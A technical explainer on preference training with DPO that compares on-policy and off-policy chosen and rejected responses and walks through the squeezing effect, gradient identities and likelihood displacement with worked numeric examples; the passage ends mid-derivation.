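# On-policy and off-policy responses on each side of a preference pair

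## What makes one side of a preference pair on-policy or off-policy?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses: a *chosen* response, which a person or another model judged better, and a *rejected* response. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the model being trained and *off-policy* if it comes from anywhere else, such as a human writer or a larger or smaller model. These labels are more informative when they describe one side of a pair at a time, because the two responses can have different sources and training pushes them in opposite directions. Researchers often apply the labels to whole datasets instead.

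The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

### Responses and their probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and sampling means drawing from those probabilities until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

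$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Such products get very small. If a response has 200 tokens and each had probability 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, even though nothing about it is unusual. For this reason people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: here the log-probability is about −139, or −0.69 per token. Dividing by the number of tokens allows a comparison between responses of different lengths. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, use this per-token figure to sort candidate rejected responses by how likely they are.

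Preference training usually follows *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the log-probability of a given set of good responses to prompts and uses no rejected responses. Preference training then measures change relative to a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the *reference policy* and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### The DPO loss

To learn from comparisons one needs a link between the quality of two responses and the chance that one of them wins. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

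$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of one unit gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

The other ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt, which the notation here leaves out, it is a sum over all possible responses:

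$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

It is zero when the two policies agree. It grows when $\pi$ often produces responses to which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives very little probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons. It then trains the policy to maximize expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so that $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that this objective has a known best solution:

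$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies up the responses with high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can afford. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

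Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels when one puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Writing $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, what remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[u(y^+) - u(y^-)\big]\Big), \qquad u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

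Here $u(y)$ is the *log-ratio* of a response, the change in its log-probability since training began. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the response's *implicit reward*, written $\hat r$. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that, in code, the loss needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two policies, which makes four numbers per pair. The formula has no term for who or what wrote a response, so DPO can run on any pair, and we can choose where each side comes from.

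### What one update does

Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ step by step against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)\, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\Big].$$

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that both responses share. The term for $y^+$ pushes up the probability of the chosen response, as an SFT step on that response would. The term for $y^-$ pushes down the probability of the rejected response, the reverse of an SFT step on that response.

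The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and small once they rank it correctly by a wide margin. If $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has gained 10 units of log-probability, and the rejected one has lost 20, then the implicit rewards differ by 3 and the weight has fallen to about 0.05. Both responses share this weight, so it shrinks for both at once.

When training starts, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every response has the same probability under both and every log-ratio is 0. Every pair in the dataset therefore has weight $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ and loss $\log 2$, about 0.69. On the first step, the push up on the chosen response and the push down on the rejected one both have the coefficient $\beta/2$, whether the model wrote the response itself or would almost never write it.

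At the start of DPO training, the policy and the reference policy give every response the same probability, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Any difference between on-policy and off-policy responses on the first step therefore has to come from the gradients of their log-probabilities. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that when the reference policy gives a chosen response almost no probability, the implicit reward goes to infinity and the weight goes to zero, so the pair contributes nothing to training. That argument lowers the reference policy's probability without lowering the policy's, though the two are equal at the start. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) correctly gives the starting weight as 0.5 and argues that it collapses after the first update, which is at least possible.

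### Three meanings of "on-policy"

In the strict sense, standard in reinforcement learning, a response is on-policy only if the current policy sampled it. After one update, the policy is a slightly different distribution, so the same response is off-policy. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, so they class ordinary DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, as having no on-policy sampling. *BPO* (2024) also distinguishes on-policy from *online* training. Online training uses new samples from intermediate versions of the model, and it is on-policy only if those samples consistently come from the same distribution as the policy being trained.

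Work on DPO mostly uses "on-policy" in a looser sense. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, count a response as on-policy if it comes from the current policy or from the SFT model at which preference training starts, and they note in a footnote that reinforcement learning usage differs. Under this definition, a dataset sampled entirely before training can still count as on-policy at the last step, when the policy may have changed a lot. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the same kind of data, completions that the model generated before training, "off-policy". Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, use "semi on-policy" for responses that they sample once from a small model, before even a short round of SFT, and then hold fixed. They expect these responses to be most informative early in training and less so as the model moves away from the version that generated them.

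"The model's own response" can mean a response from the original model or one from the fine-tuned model that initializes DPO. Cai and colleagues, who train students on a teacher's answers before running DPO, test both.

Age is better treated as a quantity than as a yes-or-no property. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures it by $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates responses. At $s = 1$ every batch is fresh, and at $s = \infty$ the starting model generates everything. The paper also tests $s = 5$, 10 and 100. Its "offline" condition, $s = \infty$, trains on the kind of data that Li and Khashabi call on-policy. This difference in terms may explain why one paper reports that "on-policy beats offline" and another that "on-policy is no better." *Understanding the performance gap between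 online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) similarly notes that an offline algorithm with a steadily refreshed dataset is in effect an online one.

The third sense depends on how probable a response is, not on which model wrote it. Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$ for some small threshold $\epsilon$, and Zhang and colleagues adopt the same rule. The reasoning is that the KL penalty discourages the trained policy from producing anything the reference policy would almost never produce. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) also uses probability in a toy experiment. Its model has only ten possible responses, and a starting probability of 0.12 stands for an on-policy response and 0.02 for an off-policy one.

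A threshold is easy to set for ten responses but harder for real text, because the probability of a response shrinks with its length. The 200-token response above had a probability near $10^{-60}$, yet a model could easily have sampled it. A fixed $\epsilon$ low enough to include it would also include a great deal of short, strange text. A per-token average handles length better, but it is still a continuous measure with no natural cut-off.

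The definitions give different labels to the pairs in Yang and colleagues' own method. They want to stop LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, from describing things that are not in the image. LLaVA writes a response, and GPT-4V, a stronger model, corrects the false sentences with as few changes as possible. The researchers fine-tune LLaVA on the corrected responses, along with ground-truth ones, and then start DPO from the fine-tuned model. The correction is the chosen response, and LLaVA's original text is the rejected one. By the probability definition, the correction is now on-policy because fine-tuning has made it likely. By the strict definition, it is off-policy because LLaVA never sampled it. The original text is also strictly off-policy, since LLaVA wrote it before the fine-tuning. It isn't on-policy under Li and Khashabi's looser definition either, because DPO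 does not start from the version of LLaVA that wrote it. It is closest to what Chen and colleagues call semi on-policy.

For DPO, the most practical usage is to call a response on-policy, or *self-sampled*, if the policy in training or a recent copy of it produced the response, and to call every other response off-policy, or *outside*. How likely a response is under the policy is then a separate property that one can measure. Self-sampled responses tend to be more likely than outside ones, but there are exceptions in both directions.

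### The four types of pair

Two sides with two possible sources give four types of pair. The names below put the source of the chosen response first.

| Pair type | Common practice |
|---|---|
| Self–self | Sample several responses from the model, rank them, and pair a good one with a bad one |
| Outside–self | Prefer a human's or a teacher model's answer to the model's own |
| Self–outside | Prefer the model's own answer to a weaker model's |
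| Outside–outside | Use a fixed dataset of responses from other models |

The original outline of DPO used self–self pairs, sampling two completions from the reference policy and asking people which is better. Lanchantin and colleagues automate the ranking. For open-ended requests, they score the samples with a reward model and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. For mathematics, they check the answers with a program and pair a random correct sample with a random incorrect one. This requires at least one of each, so the mathematics method can only use problems that the model solves some of the time.

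Outside–self pairs are standard in *preference distillation*, where a small student model learns from a stronger teacher. Chen and colleagues pair answers from their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, with the student's own, and assume that the teacher's answer is nearly always better. Self-play fine-tuning also uses outside–self pairs, over repeated rounds.

Self–outside pairs are rarer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built them for 50,000 prompts in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers as the chosen responses and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers as the rejected ones.

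Outside–outside pairs are the easiest to obtain, because someone else has already made them. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has responses from a pool of models to about 60,000 prompts. Lambert describes a newer recipe, used for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, that takes every chosen response from one large Qwen model and every rejected response from a tiny one. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, they advise running SFT on the chosen responses first. This makes the model being trained more likely to produce an outside response, though the response still comes from another model. Some datasets mix the types. Tülu 3, another open model, was trained on preference data that pooled its own completions with those of other models.

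Training on each type of pair and comparing the results usually doesn't show the effect of source alone, because source and quality tend to change together. A teacher's answer is outside, but it is also better, and probably differs in length and style too. Geng and colleagues use model size as a stand-in for quality, so in their pairs "self" also means "better on average". As a control, they reverse the pairs and prefer the smaller model's answers. That turns self–outside into outside–self, but it also makes the chosen answer the worse one. The control is sensible for their question, which was about the quality gap, but it cannot isolate source.

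Some experiments separate the two better than others. Li and Khashabi keep the training algorithm fixed and use one reward model to label both kinds of data, but the gap between chosen and rejected responses can still differ between them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, relabel UltraFeedback with the same preference model that judges their self-sampled pairs, and study the diversity and quality of responses as separate variables. Cai and colleagues control the rejected side most tightly. They fix the prompts, the chosen answers, the starting model and the training budget, check that every rejected answer is wrong, and change only the model that wrote it. The rejected answers can still differ in how wrong they are, since a program in their coding data counts as wrong whether it fails one unit test or all of them.

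## Why does an update treat likely and unlikely responses differently?

On the first step of DPO, the upward and downward pushes have equal coefficients. Their effects still differ, because an equal push moves likely and unlikely responses by different amounts and takes probability from different places. This is due to the softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities.

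### One choice among four tokens

At each position the network computes a score $z_i$, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

To make a token $y$ more likely, training moves the logits along the gradient of $\log p_y$. That gradient is $1 - p_y$ for the logit of $y$ and $-p_i$ for the logit of every other token $i$. Making $y$ less likely reverses the signs, so the logit of $y$ falls in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and every other logit rises in proportion to $p_i$. Among those other tokens, the ones that are already likely have their logits raised the most.

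Suppose there are four possible tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and we take one step of size 1 on the logits. If we push down the token with probability 0.02, the four logits change by +0.60, +0.30, +0.08 and −0.98. The table gives the new probabilities for this push and three others.

| Push | 0.60 option | 0.30 option | 0.08 option | 0.02 option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down on the 0.02 option | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
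| Down on the 0.60 option | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Up on the 0.02 option | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Up on the 0.60 option | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Pushing down the option with probability 0.02 frees only 0.015, yet the most likely option gains almost 0.09. The rest of that gain comes from the two middle options, which the update didn't directly push down. Pushing down the option with probability 0.60 frees 0.16, and the other three options all gain.

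Upward pushes have the opposite effect. Pushing up the 0.02 option roughly quadruples it and also raises the middle options, so only the top option falls. Pushing up the 0.60 option takes probability from all the others. The distribution therefore gets sharper when we push down an unlikely option or push up a likely one, and flatter when we do the opposite. Self-sampled responses tend to contain likelier tokens than outside ones, so we should expect outside–self pairs to flatten the distribution through both the chosen and the rejected response, and self–outside pairs to sharpen it through both.

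A step of size 1 is far larger than a real update, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. For a very small downward step on $y$, another option $i$ gains exactly when

$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The sum on the right is about 0.46 in this example. If $y$ is the 0.02 option, only the 0.60 option passes the test. If $y$ is the 0.60 option, every other option passes.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) named the *squeezing effect*, in which training pushes down an unlikely output and probability moves onto the output that was already most likely. They distinguish what they can guarantee from what usually happens. For a single softmax whose input features stay fixed, a downward push always lowers the probability of the option it targets and raises that of the most likely other option. The latter rises because its logit increases at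 least as much as any other option's, so its probability grows by at least as large a factor.

The other effects are trends. Likely options tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose, more strongly when the distribution is more peaked or the target is less likely. These trends follow from the inequality above, at least for small steps. A peaked distribution has a larger sum of squares, which makes it harder for an option to satisfy the inequality and gain. A smaller $p_y$ has the same effect. If all options are equally likely, they all satisfy the inequality and gain equally.

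Ren and Sutherland checked this on a toy classifier with 50 classes, taking a single step each time. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one class down spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution concentrated on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, whose probability was about $10^{-5}$, greatly raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. They treat the push on class 11 as a model of on-policy rejected responses and the push on class 42 as a model of off-policy ones.

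This calculation leaves out the chosen response. If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, the $p_i$ terms from the two pushes cancel. The chosen token's logit rises by 1, the rejected token's falls by 1, and the others don't change. Preferring the 0.30 option to the 0.02 option then gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.54, 0.05 and 0.005, so the top option loses probability. Ren (2025) accepts in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that squeezing cancels in this case. But two responses share the same preceding text only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the model predicts each response's tokens from different text, so the $p_i$ terms no longer cancel exactly.

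Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs when downward pushes are paired with upward ones, using a very small model that has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicts each token from only the previous one. The training sequences were random, so they contained no real preference to learn. Upward pushes alone made the predictions flatter, but paired upward and downward pushes of equal strength, on sequences of equal length, made them more peaked. Ren's explanation is that upward pushes spread probability across many different tokens, while downward pushes at many different places send it to the same few likely tokens.

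*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a related explanation based on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Downward pushes make the gap between the model's predictions and the training target grow fastest in the directions of highest curvature. The paper uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, but keeping them separate is clearer because the probability of chosen responses can fall for reasons other than squeezing.

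### Evidence from language models

Ren and Sutherland also ran DPO on real language models, using Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies, so neither response in a pair was sampled from the model being trained. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Almost all of these log-probabilities fell during DPO.

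To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90. This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more peaked, but weaker evidence about the cause, because any process that sharpens the predictions would raise the same total. The most likely tokens also don't have to form a sensible response together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how DPO can lead to repetitive text.

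A better test is to change how likely the rejected responses are and keep the rest of DPO the same. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. The rejected responses still came from outside the model but were now likely under it. The likelihood of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO, and the total for the most likely tokens ended lower than under the usual procedure.

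The two procedures were compared on about 1,000 test questions, with Qwen1.5-1.8B as the model and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku as judges. Before DPO, the model with the extra SFT did slightly worse, winning about 47% of comparisons according to both judges. After two epochs of DPO, it won 65% according to GPT-3.5 and 52% according to Claude. These figures were 69% and 60% after four epochs, and 67% and 54% after six. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so Claude's 52% is close to a tie, but the four-epoch results are not.

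This suggests that the probability of a rejected response matters, whoever wrote it. However, the extra SFT also showed the model twice as many responses before DPO began, which could account for some of the benefit. Ren and Sutherland did not track on-policy DPO in the same way, because its responses change with each round of sampling, so their explanation of why on-policy data helps is an inference from the toy classifier and this experiment.

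DPO scales the update for both responses in a pair by a shared weight, which shrinks as the model learns to favour the chosen response, but this is a poor defence against squeezing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that the weight shrinks too late on "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model would almost never produce. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen response's probability has not changed, the rejected response must become about a million times less likely than it was under the reference policy before the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The weight also starts at 0.5 for every pair, even when the rejected response is already very unlikely.

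Zhang and colleagues separately limit the update on the rejected response. They multiply its log-ratio by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the response's average log-probability per token falls. On COCO, an image-captioning benchmark, their full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO. The full method also changes the SFT stage and mostly uses on-policy rejected responses, so this gap does not measure the effect of the multiplier alone, but they report that the multiplier accounted for most of the gain in their ablations.

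### What self-sampling changes

So far, self-sampling has mattered only because it tends to produce likelier responses. It also has an exact mathematical consequence. If the policy itself draws the responses to a prompt, the average gradient of their log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

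*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists this standard result among the basic properties of such gradients. In the four-token example, a push on the 0.02 option moves the logits more than a push on the 0.60 option, but the model draws the 0.02 option only one time in fifty and the 0.60 option most of the time. Over many draws, the rare large pushes and the common small ones balance exactly.

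DPO weights all pairs equally on its first step, so unselected self-samples give no push on average, whether they are on the chosen or the rejected side. Any single batch will still push the model in some direction by chance. A consistent push has to come from selection or from the other side of the pair.

Suppose that we keep only the wrong self-samples, as someone might when collecting rejected answers to mathematics problems. Let $P(\text{wrong})$ be the total probability of all wrong answers. Then

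$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid y \text{ wrong}\big] = \sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \frac{\pi(y)}{P(\text{wrong})}\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \frac{\nabla P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \nabla \log P(\text{wrong}).$$

Pushing these samples down lowers the model's error rate on that prompt on average, provided that the step is small and the check that identifies wrong answers is reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the matching result for correct answers, whose average gradient is $\nabla \log P(\text{correct})$, and the same proof works for wrong ones. *RL2ML* (2026) builds on this by treating the average over a few successful samples as an estimate of the gradient.

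The two results combine neatly for self–self pairs that match random correct samples with random incorrect ones, like Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics pairs. On the first step the average push from such pairs is

$$\nabla \log P(\text{correct}) - \nabla \log P(\text{wrong}) = \nabla \log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})},$$

which raises the log-odds of a correct answer. It favours no particular wording, so all correct answers count in proportion to how often the model already gives them.

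This identity doesn't hold for text from outside the model. In the four-token example, if the 0.60 and 0.02 options are wrong, the error rate is 0.62. Pushing down the model's own wrong samples, on average, with a step of size 1 lowers the error rate to 0.47. But if the wrong answers come from another model that always gives the 0.02 option, pushing that option down moves probability onto the other wrong answer, and the error rate rises to 0.69 even though every rejected answer was wrong.

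Squeezing can continue even as the error rate falls, however. If the 0.30 and 0.02 options are wrong, pushing down wrong self-samples cuts the error rate from 0.32 to 0.13. But the correct 0.08 option also falls, to 0.06, while the other correct option rises to about 0.81. The model becomes more accurate on the problem, but its answers become less varied.

These identities hold only when the samples come from the unmodified current policy. If they come from another distribution $\mu$, the average becomes $\sum_y \mu(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$, which is the direction of an SFT step on samples from $\mu$. This pulls the policy towards $\mu$ on the chosen side and pushes it away from $\mu$ on the rejected side.

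Reinforcement learning researchers know this effect from *baselines*, constants they subtract from every reward to reduce noise. A baseline has no effect on the average gradient when the samples are on-policy, a well-known fact that *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) restates. The paper also shows that when the samples are off-policy, a baseline that softens negative rewards pulls the policy towards whatever generated the samples. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise finds that, with off-policy samples, shifting the baseline is equivalent to adding an SFT term.

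Sampling temperature can break the match between the sampling distribution and the model's own distribution. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely to be sampled. At temperature 0.5, the model in the example draws its four options with probabilities of about 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 and 0.001. Unselected samples on the chosen side then push the top logit up by 0.19 on average and the others down, which sharpens the distribution. On the rejected side, they flatten it. If both sides use the same temperature and nobody selects between the samples, the two effects cancel on the first step. In an outside–self pair, only one side is sampled from the model, so its effect is not canceled.

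A fixed dataset of self-samples gradually stops matching the policy as the policy changes. Training still pushes down mistakes as often as the old model made them, including mistakes the new model has mostly stopped making. Pushing down these now unlikely mistakes causes the same squeezing as pushing down an unlikely outside response. The shared weight also stops being equal across pairs, which disturbs the averages even if the policy has moved only a little.

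### Do rejected responses get larger gradients?

Yan and colleagues give a different reason for treating the two sides differently. The DPO loss depends on the two current probabilities only through their ratio $\pi^-/\pi^+$, where $\pi^+$ is the probability of the chosen response and $\pi^-$ that of the rejected one. Differentiating with respect to each probability gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

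If the chosen response has a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.02, the rejected side's derivative is 15 times as large. As the rejected response's probability $\pi^-$ approaches zero, its derivative goes to infinity and the chosen side's derivative goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one. On this view, on-policy data helps because its rejected responses start out more likely and so take longer to reach probabilities low enough to cause this problem.

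The algebra is right, but training adjusts the parameters, not $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ directly. A change in the parameters moves a small probability by only a small amount, since $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi$. Multiplying each derivative by its own probability cancels the ratio and leaves the DPO gradient from the previous section, in which both sides have the same coefficient.

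Yan and colleagues' appendix shows this cancellation. When they derive the gradient with respect to a single token's logit, both sides have the same leading factor, multiplied by one minus a term for the token itself. They describe the token-level gradients as "at the same scale level" and accept that DPO may cause no numerical instability for a single token, but maintain that the effect still matters over the whole sequence. However, the gradient of a sequence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, which can be large for a long response with many unlikely tokens, whether it is chosen or rejected.

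If two 200-token responses differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, one is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as probable as the other. The push on a token's own logit varies far less. It is proportional to $1 - p$, which is 0.98 for a token with probability 0.02 and 0.40 for one with probability 0.60, so the unlikely token gets a push about two and a half times as large.

Yan and colleagues also plot the gradients in their ten-response toy experiment, and the gradient on the rejected side does grow sharply. These are derivatives with respect to probability, so the plot confirms the formula but doesn't show that the parameters respond in the same way. Their account also differs from Ren and Sutherland's about where lost probability goes. Yan and colleagues expect it to disperse at random over responses outside the training data, but under the softmax calculation it goes mainly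 to responses that are already likely.

Their remedy does not depend on the ratio argument. They give each side its own $\beta$ and lower the one for the rejected side, which weakens the push on rejected responses. That push evidently does some good as well as harm. In a poem-writing task with the chosen side's $\beta$ at 0.1, performance stopped improving once the rejected side's $\beta$ went below about 0.08, and they warn that weakening the push too far turns DPO into something close to SFT.

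### Removing each side's push

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied that balance over whole training runs. They object to explaining DPO by the effect of one downward push alone, because the upward push acts at the same time and the model keeps changing.

The method takes the final model's responses to held-out prompts, then tests at earlier checkpoints whether the gradient from each side of the preference pair would make those responses more or less likely. A positive score means that the gradient moves the model towards its final state, not necessarily that it makes the model better.

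When Pythia-2.8B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, the effects of the two pushes depended on the prompts. On prompts similar to the training data, the push on chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the push on rejected responses made no clear contribution. On prompts from a different dataset, the push on chosen responses initially moved the model towards its final answers and the push on rejected responses moved it away, but later in training these effects reversed. With Qwen3-1.7B, too, the push on rejected responses steadily moved the model towards its final answers only in the later phase.

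Wang and colleagues tested whether a side with a negative score simply hinders training. In one run they removed the push on rejected responses early in training, and in another they removed the push on chosen responses late in training. Each removal came when that side's score was negative, and each lowered the model's win rate. They conclude that the rejected side restrains the early upward push and the chosen side restrains the later downward push.

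They also tried a softer version that gradually shifts the relative strength from the chosen side to the rejected side. It beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. At its extremes, the schedule removes one side completely, which hurt performance in the ablation. The two results are compatible if reducing one side's strength at the right time helps but removing that side for a whole stage does not.

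The ablation suggests that squeezing is not a good reason to drop rejected responses altogether. Even with outside–outside pairs, where squeezing should be strongest, the model did worse without the early downward push. Wang and colleagues did not vary the source of the rejected responses in DPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-sampled ones would restrain the model better. They also studied PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that train on fresh samples from the model. In both, the downward push worked against the final answers throughout and largely offset the upward push, with no late reversal. Those methods also differ from DPO in how they score and weight responses, so fresh sampling is only one possible explanation for the difference.

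## Why can the chosen response become less likely?

DPO pushes the chosen response's probability up at every step, but the response often ends training less likely than it started. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses fall during training. The same definition applies to a single pair.

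The DPO loss allows the chosen response to become less likely because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and the difference has grown from 0 to 20, which reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. The loss is the same whether the chosen response gained 20 units of log-probability and the rejected one stayed where it was, each moved by 10 in the intended direction, or the chosen response lost 10 and the rejected one lost 30.

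Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, give an example from a real model. The prompt asks how many minutes a printer needs for 200 pages at 17 pages per minute. Both responses correctly answer 12, and their reward scores are 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen response from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. The gap grew from 29.1 to 321.7, so training succeeded by the measure DPO uses, even though the chosen response became more than $10^{46}$ times less likely.

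A fall like this can be harmless, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and the model may still give it in another wording. The effect depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a case simple enough to exclude most of these explanations. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output a single token indicating whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged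 over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
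| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Displacement was benign when the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, but when their meanings were similar, some of the probability moved to tokens that meant the opposite of the chosen one. The results were similar for base models without SFT.

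This seems to conflict with the softmax calculation, in which a chosen and a rejected token at the same position cancel each other's effect on all other tokens, so that only the chosen token's logit rises. But that calculation treats the logits as free to move separately. In a language model, the network turns the preceding text into a hidden vector $h$, each token $i$ has its own vector $W_i$, and the logit is the dot product $W_i \cdot h$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes the logit of every token $i$ in proportion to

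$$W_i \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}).$$

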